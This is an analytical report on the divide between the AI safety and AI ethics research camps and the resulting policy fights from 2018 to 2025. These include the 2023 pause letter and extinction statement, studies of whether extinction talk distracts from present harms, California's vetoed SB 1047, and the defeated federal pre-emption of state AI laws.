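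The ethics camp started from systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial software that identified people's gender from photographs was wrong for up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Gebru became a co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 Gebru and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper, and she said she had been fired while Google said she had resigned. Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots*, named after the paper, collects the press coverage, which made Gebru the best-known example of a critic silenced by her own company.

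Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identify each camp's main complaint about the other. The ethics camp's "distraction argument" is that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. The safety camp's "scoping argument" is that the ethics camp's recommendations, such as "justice", are too vague for engineers to implement. Safety researchers also complained that the ethics camp judged AI by its current failures and ignored how quickly it was improving.

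The distraction argument is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016, and some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022 worried that stories about superintelligence drew attention away from more pressing problems.

A few people rejected the choice between addressing AI's current harms and addressing existential risk. Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity without reaching human-level intelligence. On that view, a system that spreads false information during a nuclear crisis is a concern for both camps.

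### How far apart the camps were

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics by tracking who wrote papers together. They took 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each paper and author by the keywords in the papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 percent of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of the pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. If the labels had been assigned at random over the same network, the figure would have been 21.5 percent.

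The separation is real, but smaller than it looks from the headline figure. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the camps depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors sat on 58 percent of the shortest routes between them. But when the labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of academic networks in general. In the network, 51 percent of authors had used both vocabularies in their work. Many researchers evidently did some work on both subjects, even if they rarely worked with the other camp's specialists.

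A larger question is whether the camps paid any attention to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields, and used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with its own. They sorted the papers into four types:

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
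|---|---|
| Disengagement: hardly discusses it | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: sets its concerns alongside, without debating them | 72 |
| Critical bridging: argues with it and builds something shared | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit it | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 1.5 percent of the ethics papers were confrontational, though that was about four times the rate among safety papers.

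The 95 percent figure overstates the hostility, and perhaps the division too. Someone who writes a paper about making an image classifier resistant to tampering has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. The ratings are also rough. The model's ratings matched the researchers' only moderately at first, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that papers may not reflect what happens on social media and internet forums, where much of the quarrel took place.

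AI safety and AI ethics researchers both worked on explaining how models reach their outputs, on unreliable benchmarks and on weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields dealt with public oversight backed by enforceable authority, as did one of the 21 bridging ethics papers and seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the ethics researchers who most disliked the safety camp's account of the danger wanted a similar remedy.

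The two camps agreed less about openness. Safety researchers mostly discussed the risk that criminals could misuse freely downloadable models, while ethics researchers asked who would control AI if only a few companies had it. A bill that restricts the release of model weights therefore strains an alliance between the camps more than a bill that requires audits does.

### The "TESCREAL" label

In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres began using the label "TESCREAL" for the beliefs they saw behind the safety camp and the AI companies. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the older movements hope to use technology to transform human beings and spread them through space. "Rationalism" here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to work out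 how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists think the far future should weigh heavily in that calculation.

Gebru and Torres make the case most fully in a 2024 article. They argue that these movements overlap in members and donors, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and together explain why people race to build artificial general intelligence while warning that it could kill everyone. They propose giving up on general intelligence and building systems for well-defined tasks instead, because engineers can test such systems.

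Part of this was easy to support, as Semafor reported that wealthy technologists had paid for much of the safety camp's work and had an outsized influence on how people discussed AI. The claim about eugenics was more contentious, and critics had already used it against the pause campaign. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that several of the campaign's backers were longtermists and that critics traced longtermism to the eugenics movement. The pause letter itself listed eugenics among the practices that society had been right to stop.

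Members of the movements on the list objected quickly. The transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the idea to a conspiracy theory and said it left out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the seven groups hold different beliefs and often disagree with one another.

The TESCREAL label's biggest political weakness is that it groups opponents together. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, called himself a "TESCREAList" in his social media profile, while Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the large AI projects. Gebru and Torres reply that both men believe in the same godlike machine. That may be right as intellectual history, but a legislator counting votes for an audit rule would find the two on opposite sides. The label also obscures an agreement, because Gebru and Torres want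 to give up on building general intelligence, which is close to what supporters of a ban want.

### What early policymakers responded to

Before 2023, American politicians heard little from the safety camp. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied three other frames that competed for politicians' attention between 2017 and 2019. The innovation frame presented AI as a source of growth and jobs, the ethics frame as a source of bias and other social harms, and the competition frame as a contest with China. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, and counted the keywords associated with each frame.

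Members of Congress took up the ethics frame faster than the public did. It rose from almost none of their tweets about AI to around half in three years, while the competition frame rose from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics frame grew only from around 5 or 6 percent of tweets to 8 percent.

Schiff then tested whether Congress followed the public. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI, members of Congress tweeted about 22 percent more than normal. The increase was 20 percent for the innovation frame, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, but the ethics and competition increases were not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence over how much attention politicians paid to ethics, although many governments and companies had said the public should.

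The finding is weaker than it sounds because people who use the hashtag #AI are mostly enthusiasts and professionals. Members of Congress also posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect. Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, since the same event could have prompted everyone to post. The study still shows that Congress's interest in ethics grew without much visible push from the wider public, so that interest probably came from researchers, advocacy groups and journalists.

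In a 2023 study, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the message relied on a story or on expert information, and recorded which offices followed up. Stories worked about as well as expert information, though a follow-up is much weaker evidence of influence than a vote. The result meant that campaigners with few experts could still get legislators' attention, but also that a vivid story about a dangerous machine could compete with evidence.

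### March 2023: the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the demand did not cover most AI research or systems already on the market.

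The letter also contained moderate proposals, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated content, audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The ethics camp had been asking for some of these for years. More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of the month, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The signatories included Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

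The letter cited 12 pieces of research, including the paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported the reaction within days. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of Gebru's paper, said the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, said AI did not need human-level intelligence to make existential threats worse. She found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda after reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter under his ownership.

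Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people meant only that they supported the sentence that cited them, and that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. Dan Hendrycks, another researcher cited in the letter, stood by it, saying it was sensible to plan for unlikely events with devastating consequences.

In a joint statement, the paper's authors said they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. This was what Benford called a diagnostic dispute. Mitchell and Tegmark could probably have agreed on the wording of a watermark rule, but they disagreed about who was endangering whom. Mitchell's side blamed executives who deployed flawed products, so an appeal that Musk had signed and his foundation had helped to fund looked like part of the problem. Musk also set up his own AI company, xAI,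 that year.

Roytburg and Miller list "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium as evidence that the safety and ethics camps share a critique. Some prominent people outside the safety camp did sign, but Gebru, Bender and Mitchell publicly objected, so it is hard to accept that the ethics camp broadly supported it.

The letter also drew practical objections. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly complained that the letter lacked technical detail. No leading lab announced a pause.

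### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he wrote that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that countries that agreed to the halt should track every specialised AI chip and be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

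Yudkowsky made these demands politely, in a mainstream magazine, and called the six-month pause better than nothing. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands made with moderate tactics, like his, had little effect on support for moderates. His airstrike proposal complicates the comparison, because many readers took it as a call for violence. Vice headlined its article *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Within days, Yudkowsky said that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons, and that a treaty backed by lawful force was different from violence by private individuals.

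His allies disagreed about whether the article would help. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter expected it to make the safety camp less credible to people who were sympathetic but wanted to use AI. Another predicted a positive radical flank effect, in which a radical position makes moderate ones more acceptable. A third showed the article to four friends who did not work on AI, though she acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. One thought drastic caution made sense, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

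At a White House briefing, a reporter asked about the article's prediction that everyone would die, and people laughed. Nobody seems to have measured the article's effect on public views of the pause letter or of moderate regulation. It influenced later activists, including those in PauseAI, a protest group founded that spring.

### May 2023: the extinction statement

The safety camp's next public appeal proposed no remedy. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to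 speak freely about the dangers.

When they announced the *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window". They also noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but nobody from Meta had.

Leaving out the remedy was an effective way to build a coalition. A person who wanted to ban superintelligence could sign alongside a person whose company was trying to build it. In Benford and Snow's terms, the sentence contained a diagnosis and a reason for urgency but no plan, so each signatory could supply one. However, the chief executives' signatures strengthened the suspicion that warnings of extinction served the companies' interests.

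In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, pointed out that the subject had already reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic audits, said that talk of extinction was diverting regulators from problems they could work on immediately. But some executives made the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg of Meta, which was releasing its models openly, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Each camp could therefore accuse the other of helping an AI company.

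That September, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, divided the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The reformers were the ethics camp, and Schneier and Sanders openly sided with them. The warriors talked about China and national security. The essay is a good guide to the vocabulary of the time, but calling Hinton and Bengio "doomsayers" put scientists who wanted government oversight under the same label as Yudkowsky.

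### Whether talk of extinction distracted people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested a prediction of the distraction argument. They ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from an online panel. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

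Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five news headlines with short introductions about AI's extinction risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious each would be.

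Headlines about extinction made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of catastrophe on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of these headlines on people's views of immediate harms, relative to the views of people who read nothing. If the distraction argument is right, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
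|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted for multiple tests because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Only the lower impact rating in the second experiment points clearly towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not repeat it. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

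These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. People on the safety side welcomed them, although *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objected to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in announcing them. The results are much weaker evidence about what the ethics camp feared most. Buolamwini complained that extinction talk redirected resources and legislators' attention, and a survey of the public cannot measure either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI's humanlike image, makes the same distinction.

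The limited evidence on funding does not suggest an immediate loss for AI ethics work. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society. However, grants take months to arrange, so these could reflect decisions made before the spring.

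The safety camp had a different reason to worry about its message, because warnings of extinction may be a poor way to recruit the public even if they do no harm to other causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation. They report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages of this kind on 1,063 people. This fits the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

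### Autumn 2023: the order, the summit and the openness statement

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had reached that level. The order also told federal agencies to act on workers' rights, privacy, fraud, and discrimination in housing and benefits, and Buolamwini praised how much it covered. Concern about extinction does not seem to have distracted officials from these present harms.

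The ethics camp had a stronger case against the British government's summit, which opened at Bletchley Park two days later. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned misuse or loss of control of frontier AI, and only one covered effects on society, including democracy and fairness. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle bias and disinformation. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes.

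Not all British lawmakers shared the summit's priorities. The following February, a House of Lords committee said that fears about existential risk were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it could not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the committee's view, argues that both sides of the debate give too little weight to harms in poorer countries, such as the disinformation Kenya had already experienced.

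Open-source groups made their case on 31 October, the day before the summit, in a joint statement published by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng were among those who signed it. The signatories accepted that people could abuse openly available models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They warned that rushing into the wrong rules could concentrate power in a few companies.

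The statement used the word "safety" for its own side, which made it harder to present the dispute as safety against recklessness. It also connected the open-source groups to the ethics camp, because both worried about who controlled AI. Some of its backers were more combative elsewhere. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open competitors. The executive order did not settle how to treat models with freely available weights, and instead asked the Commerce Department to consult on them. In 2024 the dispute became a fight over a particular bill, California's SB 1047.

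### Whether the pause demand made these measures easier

The sequence fits the radical flank explanation well. In March campaigners demanded a halt, and by November two governments had adopted milder measures. Several of the letter's lesser requests had been partly met.

| Request in the March letter | Position in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | No government or leading lab adopted it |
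| New regulators for AI | Two safety institutes that could test models but not regulate companies |
| Tracking of powerful systems and computing facilities | US reporting rules above set thresholds |
| Watermarks | US order for federal guidance, after voluntary company promises in July |
| Independent audits | Companies reported their own tests; outside testing was voluntary |
| Liability for harm | No new US or British law |

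But most of these ideas predated the letter. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and a federal agency had issued a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. European lawmakers had been arguing since 2022 about how their planned AI Act should treat general-purpose models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given hundreds of millions of people a reason to ask their governments about AI. They probably prompted both the letter and much of the official response. If so, the response would have come after the letter even if the letter had no influence on it.

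The case that the letter influenced policy is stronger in Britain. On 29 March, a week after the date on the letter, the government published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators and stressed innovation. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed existential threats with them. By 7 June he had announced the summit. His priorities changed in those ten weeks, but the possible causes include the letter, Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement, the executives and Sunak's wish to give Britain a leading role.

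The extinction statement probably mattered more than the pause letter. It gave officials a warning from eminent scientists without asking for a particular policy, so they could accept the warning and choose their own response, as Reagan had with the Freeze. The letter may have helped by making a statement with no demands look cautious. Altman and Hassabis, who had not signed the letter, signed the statement two months later. But the statement was also much easier for an AI company to sign, and nobody has shown that they would have refused without the letter.

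American accounts suggest that present-day harms were an important reason for Biden's executive order. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and learned about voice cloning, and that the latest *Mission: Impossible* film had added to his worries. The pause campaign may also have contributed by helping to keep AI in the news, but these accounts give little support to the idea that Biden chose the order as a compromise with people who wanted a halt.

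To tell whether the pause demand contributed to the milder measures or only came before them, a researcher would need to know whether officials had the demand in mind when they chose those measures, or whether public support for audits rose more among people who had heard of the demand than among similar people who had not. Nobody appears to have collected either kind of evidence in 2023. The flank experiments offer only weak guidance because they did not test officials.

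Neither the order nor the summit needed a legislature's approval, so they are weak evidence of which AI rules could pass one. Congress enacted no broad AI law that year, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

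## 2024 to 2026: state AI laws and the fight over federal pre-emption

The American and British measures of 2023 did not need a legislature's approval. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, put many of the same moderate proposals into a bill, SB 1047. The California legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Over the next two years California, New York and Illinois adopted several of its provisions in milder laws, while the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

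### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same line as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that reached Newsom, a developer of such a model would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training began, publish it without its trade secrets, and be able to shut the model down;
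- test the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report;
- tell the state attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harm meant harm on the scale of a mass-casualty biological attack or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. If a violation caused injury or damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the state could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

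The bill would have required companies that rented out computing power to check who was buying enough to train such a model. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers. Existing law mainly covered workers who reported a breach of state law, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) explains, but an employee might think a model dangerous without being able to name a law it broke.

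### Amendments that won over one company

The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. That version would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In August 2024 Wiener dropped all three provisions. The new standard was "reasonable care", which Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* is the most common one in injury law. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. Another amendment limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

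Some changes made the bill stricter. The June version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, set the start of audits for 2028, but the final version moved it to 2026. The final version also required developers to publish their safety plans, while earlier drafts only required them to send the plans to the new agency.

Anthropic, which had asked for many of the amendments, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and it told lawmakers that such policies were a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on a model. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. On 29 August the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 9. Votes against the bill had risen from one to nine even though it had become milder on balance, probably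 because opponents had spent the summer organising.

### Unions and open-source groups on opposite sides

The bill's three sponsors gave different reasons for it. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was worried about catastrophe. Encode Justice was a youth organisation that campaigned on AI, and Economic Security California Action wanted to hold large technology companies to account. They could work together because their accounts of the problem all led to the same duties, an example of frame bridging.

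Unions and women's groups also backed SB 1047. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists the service workers' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, the state labour federation and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA among the bill's supporters. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reports that SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, then its members' experience of fake pornography and stolen likenesses. The National Organization for Women argued that disasters caused by AI would fall hardest on vulnerable groups. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, compared AI with social media, which legislators had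 not regulated until the damage was hard to undo.

SB 1047 did not address the central concerns of any of these groups. The Verge suggests that they saw strategic value in joining the coalition, and the president of the National Organization for Women regarded the bill as part of a wider effort to hold technology companies accountable. The alliance was therefore easy to form, but Newsom could also divide it. SAG-AFTRA had also backed bills to regulate digital replicas of performers. Newsom signed two of them on 17 September, so the union had won what it cared about most before he decided on SB 1047.

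Open-source groups had a more direct stake in the bill. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener jointly with Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds them. They supported the bill's aims and its plan for a public computing cluster. Their main complaint was that developers would be responsible for what other people did with a model. They argued that an open model is a general tool like a word processor, and that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that no user will write a ransom note with it.

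The August amendments addressed part of this complaint. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have had no duties under the bill. The duty to shut a model down would have covered only copies that the developer controlled, and the developer would have been responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". But the developer would still have had to take reasonable care that other people's adapted copies posed no unreasonable risk. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A company that has published its weights can do neither, so it would have found the same duty harder to meet.

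Few open developers spent $100 million on a model in 2024, and Meta was the clearest case. But many smaller developers built on Meta's models and would have lost out if Meta had stopped releasing its best ones. After the bill passed, Mozilla asked Newsom to consider the harm to open-source AI and look for alternatives (*Statement on SB 1047*, 2024). The bill reserved a seat on its supervisory board for the open-source community, but that did not change the duty of care.

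Other alliances were just as mixed. Elon Musk and the unions backed the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker, opposed it alongside Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump.

### "Light touch" and "kill switch"

Both sides tried to define SB 1047 before the public had read it. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" that would turn the companies' own voluntary promises into law. Opponents wrote about kill switches, prison and the end of open-source AI. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), business groups agreed that AI safety was critical but called the customer checks "industry-killing". The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) said an earlier version amounted to "a gradual legislated phasing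 out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

Some of these descriptions were wrong. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. As Brookings points out, perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway, probably because the claim about jail was easier to understand than a correction that required explaining criminal law.

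Poll results on the bill varied with how the questions described it. Surveys for a group that favoured regulation found that most Californians supported it. In a Chamber of Commerce poll, respondents were told that the bill would create a new regulator and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 46 percent opposed it while 28 percent were in favour. The bill covered a small startup only if it could spend $100 million training a model.

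The supporters' framing had a weakness. The committee analysis quoted a warning that loss of control over AI could end in human extinction, then described the bill's requirements as "not onerous". These claims are compatible, since a light precaution against a terrible risk is still worth taking. But legislators who believed the warning might wonder why the requirements were so light, while others might see little need for any bill.

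### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their cost and size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial, without taking into account whether AI was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

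He accepted much of the safety camp's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted", and said a California-only approach might be justified if it rested on evidence. He did not mention audits. His objection was closer to the ethics camp's approach, which looks at where people use a system and whom it affects. He pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

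A year later Newsom signed a law that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold alone cannot explain the veto. He may still have been consistent, because a badly placed threshold does less damage in a law that mostly requires companies to provide information than in one that can block a release. He was also under pressure from Pelosi and the state's largest technology companies. He began the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

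Some safety campaigners concluded that moderation had gained them nothing. If companies would fight a bill this mild, they argued, the movement might as well ask for a pause and try to shift the range of acceptable policies. That reading leaves out Anthropic's change of position and the bill's large majorities in the legislature. The bill needed only the governor's signature to become law, so its failure is weak evidence that moderate proposals were impossible.

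### Safety institutes become security and standards bodies

In his veto message, Newsom named the US AI Safety Institute as a body already developing evidence-based guidance. A month earlier, SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, had asked him for the veto and recommended the institute as the better way to make frontier models safe. The institute was renamed within nine months of the veto.

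The word "safety" had already become contentious. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* reported in 2024 that everyone claimed to support AI safety, but some meant preventing extinction and others meant preventing discrimination or stopping chatbots from repeating falsehoods. When Google's image generator over-corrected for racial bias and produced implausibly diverse historical figures, critics on the right treated the company's safeguards as political censorship. Musk began using "safety" to mean AI without such restrictions. The label's vagueness had helped it attract allies, but it also let opponents attack all of its meanings at once.

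In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Much of the institute's other work continued, and in July it announced funding for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which is close to the safety camp's original concern.

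The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, examine foreign AI systems for hidden risks, and resist what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad. It would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

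The ethics camp lost more from these changes than the safety camp. Both governments dropped bias and kept catastrophic misuse, which they could defend as a security issue. But in the United States the safety camp also lost a body whose stated purpose was safety in general. Opponents of SB 1047 had cited that body as a reason California did not need its own law.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The companies' next aim was federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its plan for AI and published 10,068 of them. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 closely and used a language model to analyse the full set. They found that industry generally wanted innovation, global competitiveness and pre-emption, while civil society wanted accountability and safeguards. Companies largely did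 not advocate for safety in their submissions, with Anthropic a notable exception.

The contrast between the two groups is less clear than it sounds, because the study's "civil society" group included JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and trade associations, and people who answer a government consultation are not a representative sample of Americans. The technology companies' own submissions are still good evidence of what those companies wanted.

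In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. It included a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause said that startups could not comply with 50 different sets of rules, and that slowing American companies would help China. There was no federal law to replace the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

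The opposition brought together people who agreed on little else:

- Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors defended the right of states to make their own laws.
- Conservative family groups argued that the clause would stop states from protecting children online.
- Populists on the right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, presented it as a gift to technology companies that already had too much power.
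- Democrats and unions wanted to keep state rules on discrimination, consumer protection and work.
- Safety groups objected that Congress would be removing the only likely source of rules for frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a ten-year moratorium far too blunt.

Musicians mattered too, because a 2024 Tennessee law protected singers from AI copies of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, negotiated a shorter, five-year ban on state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses. Critics said the exceptions were too weak because the ban would still have covered any law that placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

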